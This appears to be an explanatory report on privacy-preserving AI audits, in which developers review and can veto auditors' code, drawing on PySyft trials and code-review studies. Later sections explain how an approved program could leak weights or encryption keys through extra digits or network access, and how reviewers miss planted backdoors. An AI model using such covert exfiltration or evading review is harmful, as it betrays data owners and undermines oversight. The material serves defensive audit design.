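# Developer review and veto of auditors' code in privacy-preserving AI audits

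## Why an audited developer gets to read the auditor's code

In an AI audit, an outside party with more access than the public examines an AI system or the company that built it. In a privacy-preserving audit, the auditor learns facts about the model or its data without receiving either. The auditor writes a program, and the developer being audited reads it and can block it before it runs. If the developer approves, the program runs on the real model or data, and the auditor receives only the result.

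The developer is the company that owns the audited model and its data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says the auditor could be a nonprofit or firm that specialises in testing AI, a law or accounting firm, a security company that tests systems by breaking into them, or a government body. Demand for auditors is rising. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement follows a September accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes that accord as voluntary.

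### What an audit can look at

A model's behavior is the easiest thing to audit. The auditor sends the model prompts and reads its responses, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) calls black-box access. Prompting covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off.

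Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, and often lets the auditor train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the auditor see and change all of the model's internal computations. An auditor who can see probabilities may not need to ask the same question hundreds of times to estimate how often the model gets it right. Further training can reveal a dangerous ability that the developer's safety training had hidden but not removed.

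How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that inputs and outputs may be enough to tell whether a system discriminates unlawfully. One commenter told the agency that to assess the damage that could follow a theft of the model, auditors need roughly what the thief would have. That includes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

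An audit can examine training data itself or use it to interpret a model's outputs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in typeset documents. The drawing would be less impressive if the training data contained many like it, and an outsider who cannot search the data cannot check whether it did.

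User logs record what people asked and what the system answered or recommended. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the open-source audit software PySyft, regards these logs as the best evidence of a system's effect on the world. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that they show how the system actually treated its users, which an auditor could only guess at by prompting the model.

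### Why developers do not hand it over

Training a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and the resulting model is a file that someone could copy. An outsider can work out some of a model's internal dimensions from its next-word probabilities alone, so harmless-looking numbers in an audit result may reveal a trade secret. Training datasets are expensive to assemble and may contain private or harmful material, and data-protection law can restrict sharing them. Details of a model's safeguards would help people who want to get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor with several clients could unintentionally pass know-how from one developer to another.

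Some of the motives are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues point out that secrecy about training data can shield a developer from copyright claims. They also note that a developer benefits from being vague about which version of a model it submitted, because it could then have one version tested and sell another.

Once someone else holds a piece of information, no technical limit remains on what they do with it, and the owner can only seek legal or social sanctions afterwards. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem. Developers therefore tend to give direct access to weights, even for high-stakes safety work, to auditors with close ties to them, such as their own employees. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside auditor who has received an unencrypted copy of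 a leading model's weights to keep a set of test questions secret.

### Copies, visits and interfaces

Until recently, an auditor who needed more access than the public product gives had three ways to get it. One was to get a copy of the model, which lets the auditor test anything in private but leaves the developer with all the risk of a leak. A copy also has drawbacks for the auditor. OpenMined's entry in a UK government collection of assurance techniques, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, mentions the computing power and engineering time needed to get a copy running, and the risk that the copy comes to differ from the model customers use.

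Working on site keeps confidential material in the building. The US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers work this way. A researcher with special sworn status enters without electronics, analyses sensitive data on a secure computer, submits the code to a staff analyst and leaves without results. If the project passes review, the analyst runs the code and sends the researcher the output. This protects the data well, but it restricts who can do the work and when, and the host has to supply rooms, machines and staff. It is still useful for the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work on the developer's premises in some cases, and they cite the "clean rooms" in which companies planning a merger let a few insulated people study confidential papers.

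The third way is an interface, or API, that the developer builds and the auditor calls over the internet. It costs far less per audit and serves many auditors at once, if they ask similar questions. An auditor with a new kind of question has to wait for the developer's engineers to add a function, and the developer can decline because of the cost. Auditors may not have time to wait. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

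An interface on the developer's servers also shows the developer every prompt. Google DeepMind researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that either the auditor handed over the test prompts or the developer handed over the weights.

### Sending the code to the data

OpenMined proposed a different kind of interface in 2023. The developer publishes mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents. The auditor uses the mock data to write and debug a program, then submits it for approval. Once approved, the program runs on the real data, which stays where it is. The auditor can ask any question that code can express, just as they could with a copy of the data.

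The French video platform Dailymotion tried this in 2023, in a project that grew out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and companies against extremist content online. Beers and Toner (2025) describe the case in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Dailymotion loaded a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. Outside researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos, and supplied their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let it run. Without seeing the data, the researchers found no disproportionate amplification of highly suggestive content. LinkedIn also took part in the project, in which four outside researchers sent queries to the two platforms.

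Such systems are based on the theory of structured transparency, which holds that each party should learn only what the parties have agreed it may learn. In 2020, Trask and colleagues divided this aim into five parts and explained them using a letter. Input privacy means that whoever processes the information cannot read it, as an envelope keeps a letter from the postal service. Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work back from the answer to the underlying information, as when the writer leaves personal matters out. Input verification shows where the contents came from, as a signature does. Output verification shows that nobody tampered with them on the way, as an unbroken wax seal does. Flow governance determines who has the authority to change the arrangement, like a safe to which only the recipient knows the combination, and it includes a developer's veto over audit code. *Exploring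 the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the scheme to AI, with the promise that small organisations could audit information they cannot access.

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result, calibrated so that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Every answer uses up part of a fixed allowance called the privacy budget. In the Dailymotion and LinkedIn trials, the platforms set this budget and PySyft enforced it.

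A secure enclave is a processor that protects the computation by encrypting everything it holds in memory with a key no software can read. So even the company operating the machine cannot see the computation, as long as it does not collude with the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation lets outsiders check what software an enclave is running. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of all the software loaded on it, and signs the hash with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the hardware. An outsider checks the signature and sends data to the enclave only if the hash matches that of the software they expected.

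None of these tools can determine whether a program ought to run. Suppose an auditor submits code that claims to measure bias but also contains hidden lines that write the model's weights into the result. An enclave would run it in secret, and the attestation would correctly show that this was the program running. Differential privacy wouldn't help either, because it protects the people whose records are in a dataset, not the developer's trade secrets. Trask and colleagues note in *Double Blind Evals* that an enclave running code one party has no reason to trust might copy that party's data out. Someone therefore has to know what the program does before the secrets go in. That job has fallen to the developer, who has the most to lose and knows best where its secrets are.

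### A reviewer with a stake in the result

The research data centers were reviewing outsiders' code before AI auditing began. But researchers there usually study the economy or the population, and the agency that checks their code has little stake in the findings, whereas an AI developer that reviews an auditor's code is itself the subject of the study.

Reading the code shows the developer what the auditor is measuring and how, which the auditor may have good reason to hide. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The power to approve the code also gives the developer control over what the auditor can find out. Beers and Toner write that in deployments up to early 2025, OpenMined's workflow gave model owners "the right to approve or deny all research questions."

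OpenMined had objected to developer-built interfaces because the company decides in advance which audits to allow. Code review lets the auditor submit any question, but the company still decides which questions get an answer, and when. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* lists it as a benefit that the data owner can review submissions "on their own time, at their own pace."

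Auditors have little bargaining power. Bucknall and colleagues write that most external audits rest on voluntary agreements, and a developer who dislikes the auditor's terms can walk away without consequences. The result across the industry, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that audits are arranged through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

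The published trials provide little evidence of how a developer would treat an audit it did not want, because every developer in them was a willing partner. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested PySyft in an enclave, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect. Both sides did have secrets in the Google DeepMind trial of August 2026, in which two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither organisation could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Code still ran only after both sides had approved it.

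Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That seems right for developers who refuse all access. The argument is weaker against a developer who rejects one particular program, because reading programs and rejecting the dangerous ones is part of what keeps the secrets safe.

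## How an audit request moves from draft to result

To begin an audit with PySyft, the developer sets up a server, loads the material it is willing to have examined and lets the auditor open an account. OpenMined's 2023 tutorial shows the whole process, using an example audit that measures the toxicity of logged text that GPT-2 generated for users.

The developer uploads the real log and a mock version that matches it in size, columns and data types. Both come with a description and the email address of someone who can answer questions. An auditor who logs in can read the description and download the mock version.

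The auditor debugs a Python program on the mock log. At this point, the toxicity scores are meaningless and the developer has learned nothing about the auditor's question.

Next, the auditor turns the program into a function and binds it to one named asset, so that an approval covers this code on this data. The auditor submits the function with a title and a description of the project, and together these make up the audit request. In condensed form, and with simpler names than in the tutorial, the code on the two sides looks like this:

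```python
# The auditor packages the analysis and submits it
@sy.syft_function_single_use(data=user_log)
def toxicity_audit(data):
    import evaluate
    scorer = evaluate.load("toxicity", module_type="measurement")
    return scorer.compute(predictions=[str(r) for r in data["result"]])

project.create_code_request(toxicity_audit, auditor_client)

# The developer reads the code, runs it and releases the result
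request.code.code
answer = request.code.unsafe_function(data=user_log.data)
answer
request.accept_by_depositing_result(answer)
```

The line that starts with @ binds the function to the log. The function passes GPT-2's responses to an existing toxicity classifier and returns only the scores, so the auditor doesn't receive the text.

OpenMined's *Part 4*, a chapter of the PySyft 0.9.0 manual, shows what the developer receives for review. In its example, a researcher wants to train a classifier on data from a cancer research center, which takes the developer's role. The center sees the researcher's name, email address and institution, the datasets the code will use, and the code itself. It has to check that the code matches the project description, that the output complies with the center's rules on releasing data, and that nothing in the code is malicious.

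According to OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)*, a request is pending, approved or denied. In the 2023 tutorial, the developer is expected to negotiate changes with the auditor by email or Slack, suggesting refinements or explaining features of the private data that affect the analysis. Meanwhile, the auditor can check the request's status but cannot see the real data or the developer's deliberations.

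### Who sees the answer first

In the tutorial, the developer runs the auditor's program on the real log and displays the result before calling `accept_by_depositing_result`, the function that releases it. OpenMined's outline of this step mentions reviewing the code against mock data, but the tutorial's code skips that review and uses the real data. The developer therefore knows what the audit found before deciding whether to release it to the auditor.

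Developers have a legitimate reason to review an audit's output before releasing it. A program whose code seemed harmless can still return private information, and this review is the last chance to catch it. But it also lets a developer withhold a result because it is embarrassing.

The release function also takes its value from the developer. The tutorial's code doesn't check that this value matches what the program returned, so a dishonest developer could run the audit and deposit a different number.

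Version 0.9.0 changed the mechanism but kept the order of the steps. In the medical example, the center first runs the researcher's code on the mock data. The classifier gets 67% of the training cases and 59% of the test cases right, the same as when the researcher ran it, because the code fixes its random seed. The center then runs the code on the real data, where the figures are 99% and 97%. After that it calls `request.approve()`, which changes the permission on the function. The call does not require a result from an earlier run, so a center could apparently approve the code without seeing the answer. OpenMined still teaches running the code before approving it in the latest edition of the chapter.

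OpenMined's newer client reverses this order. In the example on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the data owner approves a job and then runs it. Sharing the output with the submitter is a separate setting in the run command, so a developer who has approved a program has not yet committed to releasing its output. *Auto-approval* describes a background service that approves a job if the script's hash, the file names and the submitter match what the developer specified in advance.

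When the developer approves code before it runs, the decision can depend only on the code, its stated purpose and the auditor's identity. That benefit is lost if the developer can still inspect the output and withhold it. Sending the results of all approved code directly to the auditor would preserve the benefit, but the developer could no longer check the output for leaks before its release.

According to OpenMined, the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers also make the decision first, but an insider still handles the result before the researcher gets it. Visiting researchers have a large advantage over an auditor who uses PySyft, because they develop their analysis on the sensitive data itself and know what the data looks like before they submit anything.

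### Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The Christchurch Call's project on algorithms brought the workflow to two large platforms in 2023. Beers and Toner describe the Dailymotion trial as the first use of an integrated tool of this kind for outside research on social media. New Zealand and Microsoft funded the project, and development was planned to take nine months and cost about US$1.5 million, according to RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022).

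Dailymotion loaded 10 million records of video recommendations. According to OpenDP, a project that develops software for differential privacy, LinkedIn loaded about 70 million rows, each recording the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. The four auditors worked remotely, three from the United States and one from the United Kingdom. The first auditor gathered descriptive statistics for the others to build on.

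*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the results and calls the four auditors independent, which seems to mean independent of the platforms. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the project's technical report, and the 2025 paper lists all four under OpenMined.

Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed each query by hand before approving it, while LinkedIn relied on its privacy budget, which the software applied automatically to every request. Wagh and colleagues do not report whether anyone at LinkedIn also read the code.

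Wagh and colleagues present manual approval as Dailymotion's alternative to differential privacy, but according to OpenMined's entry in the UK government collection, both platforms used differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues also mention a differentially private calculation on the Dailymotion data, so the division between the platforms was probably less clear than they suggest.

At Dailymotion, the auditors asked how three recommendation algorithms handled suggestive videos. The company gives each video a suggestiveness score that combines signs of violence and sexual content. Algorithm A, which accounted for 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5.

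Wagh and colleagues suspect that Dailymotion separated the content on purpose, to keep brands away from it or to comply with regulation. The recommendation records can show the pattern but not the reason for it, so the auditors would have needed Dailymotion to explain or to approve a request about something other than those records.

The auditors also measured how unequally each system spread its recommendations. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets the same share and approaches 1 when a single item gets everything. Wagh and colleagues report these figures:

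| Recommendation system | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* highlights the contrast between the platforms. This contrast is hard to interpret because the LinkedIn data covered only the top post of each session, and a professional network's feed serves a different purpose from a video site's recommendations. The difference between Dailymotion's algorithms is easier to interpret. The difference between LinkedIn's two rankers is hardly larger than the margins of error.

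On LinkedIn, the auditors also studied activity across 18 industries and how the choice of algorithm affected the distribution of job advertisements. Technology, finance and law were over-represented by a factor of two to three compared with their share of US employment, and manual work was under-represented. Office workers use LinkedIn more than manual workers do, so the same skew would appear even if the algorithm treated every post alike. Wagh and colleagues therefore go too far in taking it as proof that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias.

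Even so, the auditors got real numbers from production data they never saw, some of them unflattering. The company let them report that a tenth of its videos receive three quarters of its main algorithm's recommendations, so it was not approving only harmless questions.

The work was harder than it looks in the tutorial. Wagh and colleagues say that the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without mock data, but the mock data also misled the auditors. It was smaller than the real dataset, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that had worked on the mock data had problems on the real data, and the auditors had to learn what the real data was like from the results of one request after another. When a person reviews every request, these extra requests take up the developer's time as well as the auditor's. When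 a privacy budget applies, they can also use up budget that the auditor wanted for the actual question.

None of these accounts gives the time between a request and its approval. The whole project ran for almost 14 months, from September 2022 to 11 November 2023, but that includes building the software. Beers and Toner report that because the researchers never saw Dailymotion's data, the trial did not need an extensive legal review.

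### What became of Twitter's part

Twitter backed the Christchurch project and had its own partnership with OpenMined. It had published a study of how its algorithms amplified political content, but had released only aggregate data, too little for outsiders to replicate the findings. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* proposed letting outsiders repeat the analysis on synthetic data first, and the company hoped to open the real data to them later through privacy-protecting tools. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* credits the initiative to Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability.

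Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, five weeks after the Christchurch announcement, and disbanded that team. Markus Luczak-Roesch, an information systems researcher at Victoria University, wrote a month later that everyone the New Zealand government had planned to work with was gone. The NZ Herald quoted his view that the work would probably never happen, although Twitter remained a member of the Christchurch Call.

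He seems to have been right. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter alongside the other two but report no findings from it, and OpenMined's government entry lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. *Musk's Twitter Shake-Up Could Deliver a Critical Blow to Social Media Research*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, points out that nothing obliged platforms to give researchers data. A change of owner was enough to end the plan without anyone having to reject audit code.

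### Searching a private training set

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to try the same workflow on training data instead of recommendation logs. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a collection of more than 200,000 documents. Most of the collection was ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had added a private dataset rich in material about three biological agents. The auditor had to find out whether the collection contained such material.

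The agents were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a respiratory virus that is harmless to most adults. They stood in for more dangerous agents. The auditor wrote a keyword search, tested it on mock data and submitted it. The search used a standard method called TF-IDF, which ranks a document highly if the search term appears often in that document and few other documents contain it.

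EleutherAI knew which documents were dangerous, so the search could be graded. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search flagged. For "subtilis", both were 0.79. For "influenza", precision was 0.21 and recall was 0.57. For "RSV", recall was 0.60 but precision was only 0.11, so about eight out of nine flagged documents were false alarms.

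That was enough to show that the material was there, which was the audit's only goal. A real auditor would have a harder time, because nobody would have labelled the dangerous documents beforehand. If a search of an unlabelled collection finds nothing, the auditor cannot tell whether the dataset is clean or the search was bad. EleutherAI concluded that auditors must measure how well their method works before they use it on data they cannot see.

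The release followed the pattern of the 2023 tutorial. The search flagged roughly 60 documents, EleutherAI inspected the results, and the auditor received a summary but not the documents. Many of the documents the search missed were about products and reagents. An auditor would need to know that to improve the search, so EleutherAI suggests that a developer could choose to release a small sample.

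### What the auditor takes on trust

An auditor who never sees an asset cannot confirm by inspecting it that it is the right one. OpenMined acknowledged this problem in 2023 and outlined five audit setups, ranging from a cheap and simple one to one with extensive checks. The first requires the auditor to trust that the developer has not faked, swapped or altered the assets, while OpenMined expected the fifth to make such tampering very difficult. The tutorial uses the first setup, as did the Dailymotion audit. That audit's findings describe Dailymotion's algorithms only if the company loaded its genuine records, and the auditors had no technical means of checking that it did.

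Genuine records can also mislead an auditor if some are missing. Beers and Toner warn that a developer could game an audit by deleting some of a model's logs. Mock data doesn't protect against this, because it shows the auditor which columns to expect but not how many rows there should be or whether the worst ones have been deleted.

The auditor also has to trust that the answer came from the submitted code. EleutherAI left verifying this to future work, along with confirming that the code ran on the promised data. An enclave's attestation can confirm which code ran, as it did in the trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, but it does not prove that the developer loaded the model its customers use. OpenMined's tutorial does not resolve how a customer could later know that an answer came from the model that passed the audit.

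## What review can catch and what fixed rules can replace

The developer trusts the auditor's program not to do damage, just as the auditor trusts the developer to load the right data. When a developer test-runs a submitted function, PySyft displays a warning that the code "could be UNSAFE", as the sample output in OpenMined's *Review Code Request* shows. The program might return private records, reveal the model's design, send data over the internet, tie up expensive computers or run an analysis the two sides never agreed on. Depending on the risk, the developer may be able to prevent it by reading the code, trying it on mock data, or limiting what any program can do and return.

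### Matching the check to the risk

If a short program returns the records it receives, a reader will see that in its last line. Running it on mock data makes this even clearer, because the output contains rows of invented users. Both checks are weaker when the program returns statistics. An average over one user is that user's record, and neither check reliably shows how many users are in a group, because that depends on the real data, which the mock data doesn't match.

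A fixed rule handles small groups better than review does. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* (2026), a study of first-year college students, published its statistics through code that withholds results for any group of fewer than ten students and records how many groups it withheld. The rule covered only outputs that went through that code, so the team also had to scan for tables from older programs. They point out that the shapes in a chart can reveal a count too.

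Some programs return a trained model, and nobody can read a model and tell whose records it has memorised. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes SACRO-ML, a software package that runs attacks on the model before it leaves a secure environment. The attacks test whether someone with the model could work out if a particular person's record was in the training data, or infer facts about that person.

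Details of the model's design are valuable and take up very little data. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, partly because of better designs. These details are hard to get through the public interface alone. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the internal width of 32 open models from the probability of each word fragment the models produced, with an average error of 23%. For models with billions of weights, they needed more than 200 billion fragments, so almost any limit on outputs would stop this method.

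The limit does not help when the auditor's program runs next to the weights, because the program can look up the model's width and return it as a single number. A test on a stand-in model would return the stand-in's width, which a reviewer might not recognise. Reading the code is the better check, since a test for bias rarely needs the model's width. In the 2024 enclave trial with GPT-2, the developer's side did not try to keep the width secret, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the setup required showing the auditor the model's architecture.

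A program that can open an internet connection can get around every limit on its official output. Reading the code is a poor defence because legitimate programs use the internet too. The toxicity audit in OpenMined's tutorial loads an existing classifier, which normally means downloading it. A test on mock data shows only the connections that the program attempts during that test. Cutting the connection is safer. OpenMined's *PySyft* describes an "air gap" setup, in which an employee carries code and results between the outside world and the machine that holds the data. The auditor then has to supply in advance everything the program needs.

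Excessive use of computing power is the easiest risk to control, because the developer can stop any program that exceeds a set time. A reviewer often cannot tell from the code how long a program will run, and testing helps little when the mock dataset is much smaller than the real one. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* lists a computing allowance set by the operator among the controls of a secure processing environment, along with logging and a ban on importing outside data without permission.

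A human reviewer is hard to replace in judging whether a program stays within the agreed audit, because that depends on the program's purpose. A fixed rule can restrict the program to one dataset, but it can't distinguish a study of toxicity from a study of political bias in the same user log. Bucknall and colleagues expect that some developers will want assurance about scope during an audit, and that this may require the developers to watch what the auditor does. Scope is also the easiest concern to abuse, because a developer can describe almost any unwelcome question as outside the agreement.

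### How often reviewers miss things

According to OpenMined, PySyft's most secure setting lets no outside code run on private data without the developer's employees "observing every line". In practice, this review would not cover all the code in the libraries that a submission imports. The function in the medical example is about twenty lines long, and four of those lines import tools from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library with far more code than anyone would read for one request.

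A reader who understands every line of a program may still not know what it is for. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the gap between capability and intent. The same command can start a routine build or give an attacker control of the computer. They tested 11 automatic detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from NPM, a public collection of JavaScript code. The detectors found between 44% and 99% of the malicious packages.

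The detector with the best overall score retrieves reports of known attacks and uses a language model to check whether a package's behavior matches its stated purpose. When Guo and colleagues used the same model with a different detector's method, which examines only the code, the share of malware detected was 49 percentage points lower. Audit requests also come with a stated purpose, so a developer could make the same comparison, but would have far fewer past attacks to learn from because the published audits involved cooperative auditors.

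People miss many faults even in short programs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's function contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

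Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and beginners fixed 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A developer's security staff would probably do better than these volunteers because they would be looking for problems, but they would have to stay alert through many harmless requests.

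In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 of 14 participants caught security problems in AI-written code without being told about them. *RippleGUItester* (2026) found that 12.2% of changes to the Firefox browser introduced a new bug despite testing and code review. The Firefox figure shows that experienced teams regularly let faults through, but it doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers miss, because it leaves out the bugs they caught.

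AI reviewers have improved, but their results vary widely by task. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested GitHub's tool on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code containing hundreds of documented flaws. The tool made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and minor style issues.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 real defects from open-source Python projects, and the best found about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A developer who judged the tool by how useful its comments were would badly overestimate how many defects it finds.

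Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *CyberDual* that three newer AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 security flaws planted as sabotage. These results probably differ from those in *CR-Bench-v2* partly because *CR-Bench-v2* tested older models, mostly on ordinary logic errors.

A developer could also learn more by testing each request on many different mock datasets instead of just one. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and monitors its behavior. The tool detected planted backdoors in 90% of its runs on individual code changes and 83% of its runs on complete software releases.

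None of these studies used audit requests, which are often shorter than the software in the benchmarks but handle more sensitive material. Even a reviewer who missed only one in ten harmful programs could let through one that leaks a secret, and the developer cannot take back a leaked secret. In practice, knowing who the auditor is also helps protect the developer, because an audit organisation caught stealing data once would have trouble finding another client.

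### How much fits in a number

Since reviewers miss things, a developer needs to know how much an approved program could leak through its output alone. Suppose the developer approves 100 runs that each return one number.

A score with three significant digits has about 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits of information (2^10 = 1,024). Computers normally store such a number with 53 binary digits of precision, so the unrounded score can carry about 53 bits. The table shows what a malicious program could leak if it used all of this space for stolen data, assuming a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each.

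| | Three significant digits | Full machine precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information in one run | 10 bits | 53 bits |
| Information in 100 runs | 1,000 bits (125 bytes) | 5,300 bits (about 660 bytes) |
| Runs needed for a 256-bit encryption key | 26 | 5 |
| Model weights copied in 100 runs | 62 | 331 |
| Runs needed for the whole model | 160 billion | 30 billion |

An auditor could not steal a large model this way, because even at full precision, 100 runs would reveal only 331 of its 100 billion weights. But 100 runs could leak an entire encryption key, whether or not the developer rounds the results. The developer can protect a key by keeping it off the machine that runs the audit. If the key is on that machine, rounding would protect it only if the developer also stopped the auditor after 25 runs.

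Rounding often removes nothing the auditor needs. In the medical example, the classifier's accuracy on the test cases is 0.972027972027972, or 139 correct answers out of 143. The rounded figure, 0.972, still identifies 139 out of 143, because one more or one fewer correct answer would change the accuracy by about 0.007. The extra digits gave the researcher no further information about accuracy, but they could have carried a hidden message.

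Defences against hackers use the same arithmetic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding a model's weights. Organisations set the limit according to the model's size, so that copying it would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the theft. Anthropic lists controls on outbound bandwidth among the protections for its own weights. A developer that already has such a limit has less reason to fear that an auditor's program will send out the model's weights.

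Counting bits does not measure how valuable they are. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, let a small language model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem. On easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only the larger model had been able to solve.

Much of that gain came from letting the small model reason for longer. On school-level maths problems, it recovered 23% when the larger model answered its questions and 19% when it answered them itself. The ten bits also helped only with the problem at hand and did not transfer the larger model's general ability. But a single yes-or-no bit is enough to reveal some secrets, such as whether a training set contains a particular publisher's books.

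### Rules that the software enforces

In PySyft, a policy is a rule that the software applies to one piece of submitted code. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains that the single-use label in the 2023 tutorial combines two policies. An input policy called `ExactMatch` binds the code to its asset, and an output policy called `OutputPolicyExecuteOnce` lets it run only once.

Developers can write their own policies. The guide builds one that permits a set number of runs and returns only certain fields. Applied to the toxicity audit, it would look like this:

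```python
@sy.syft_function(
    input_policy=sy.ExactMatch(data=user_log),
    output_policy=RepeatedCallPolicy(
        n_calls=10,
        downloadable_output_args=["score"],
    ),
)
def toxicity_audit(data):
    ...
```

The policy keeps a count between runs and returns nothing after the tenth. It selects fields by name without examining their contents, so a field called "score" could hold an entire table. OpenMined therefore presents its standard policies as something to use with manual review. To rely on the policy alone, a developer would have to add checks that the field holds a single three-digit number.

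A privacy budget, like the one in the LinkedIn trial, can replace reading the auditor's code when the only concern is the privacy of the people in the data. According to the guide, PySyft does not include a budget policy by default.

Suppose the developer sets a total ε of 1 in advance and divides it equally among 100 requests, so each gets 0.01. If each person appears in the data once, the standard method for releasing a count adds noise with an average size of 1/0.01, or 100. This noise hardly affects a count of millions of users, but it makes a count of 200 almost useless. An auditor who used the whole ε of 1 on one count would get an answer that was typically off by 1.

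The developer therefore has to choose the budget before it knows which questions will matter. The software must also be able to calculate how much one person's data can change each result, which it can do for counts and averages but not for every program an auditor might write.

### Approval without a reader

OpenMined has also published *Syft Reviewer Allowlist*, a program in its GitHub repository that approves some requests automatically. The program checks for new requests every second and immediately approves any sent from an email address on the developer's list of trusted senders. It approves requests from other senders only if their code exactly matches code that the developer has marked as trusted. All remaining requests wait for a person to review them.

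The two routes protect the developer differently. When the sender is on the list, nobody reads the program, so the developer relies entirely on the sender's honesty and account security. The list includes an OpenMined address by default.

The trusted-code route relies on an earlier human review. The software computes a hash of the request's name, description, tags and code files, so changing any character in them sends the request back to a person. This suits an audit repeated every month, but not an investigation in which each answer changes the next question.

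The service that OpenMined describes in *Auto-approval* is more flexible. In its example, the main program must match the approved version exactly, but a second file, which contains settings, only has to be present. An auditor could therefore change the settings, perhaps to study a different group of users, without waiting for another review. Before approving the program, the developer would have to consider every setting the auditor might choose, which is harder than checking one request. Software can also approve code that the developer never sees, if it can confirm that the code uses only permitted operations.

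### Who writes the rules

The developer controls the fixed rules in every version of PySyft. An auditor proposes a policy by attaching it to the submitted function, but the developer decides whether to accept it, and only the developer manages the allowlists.

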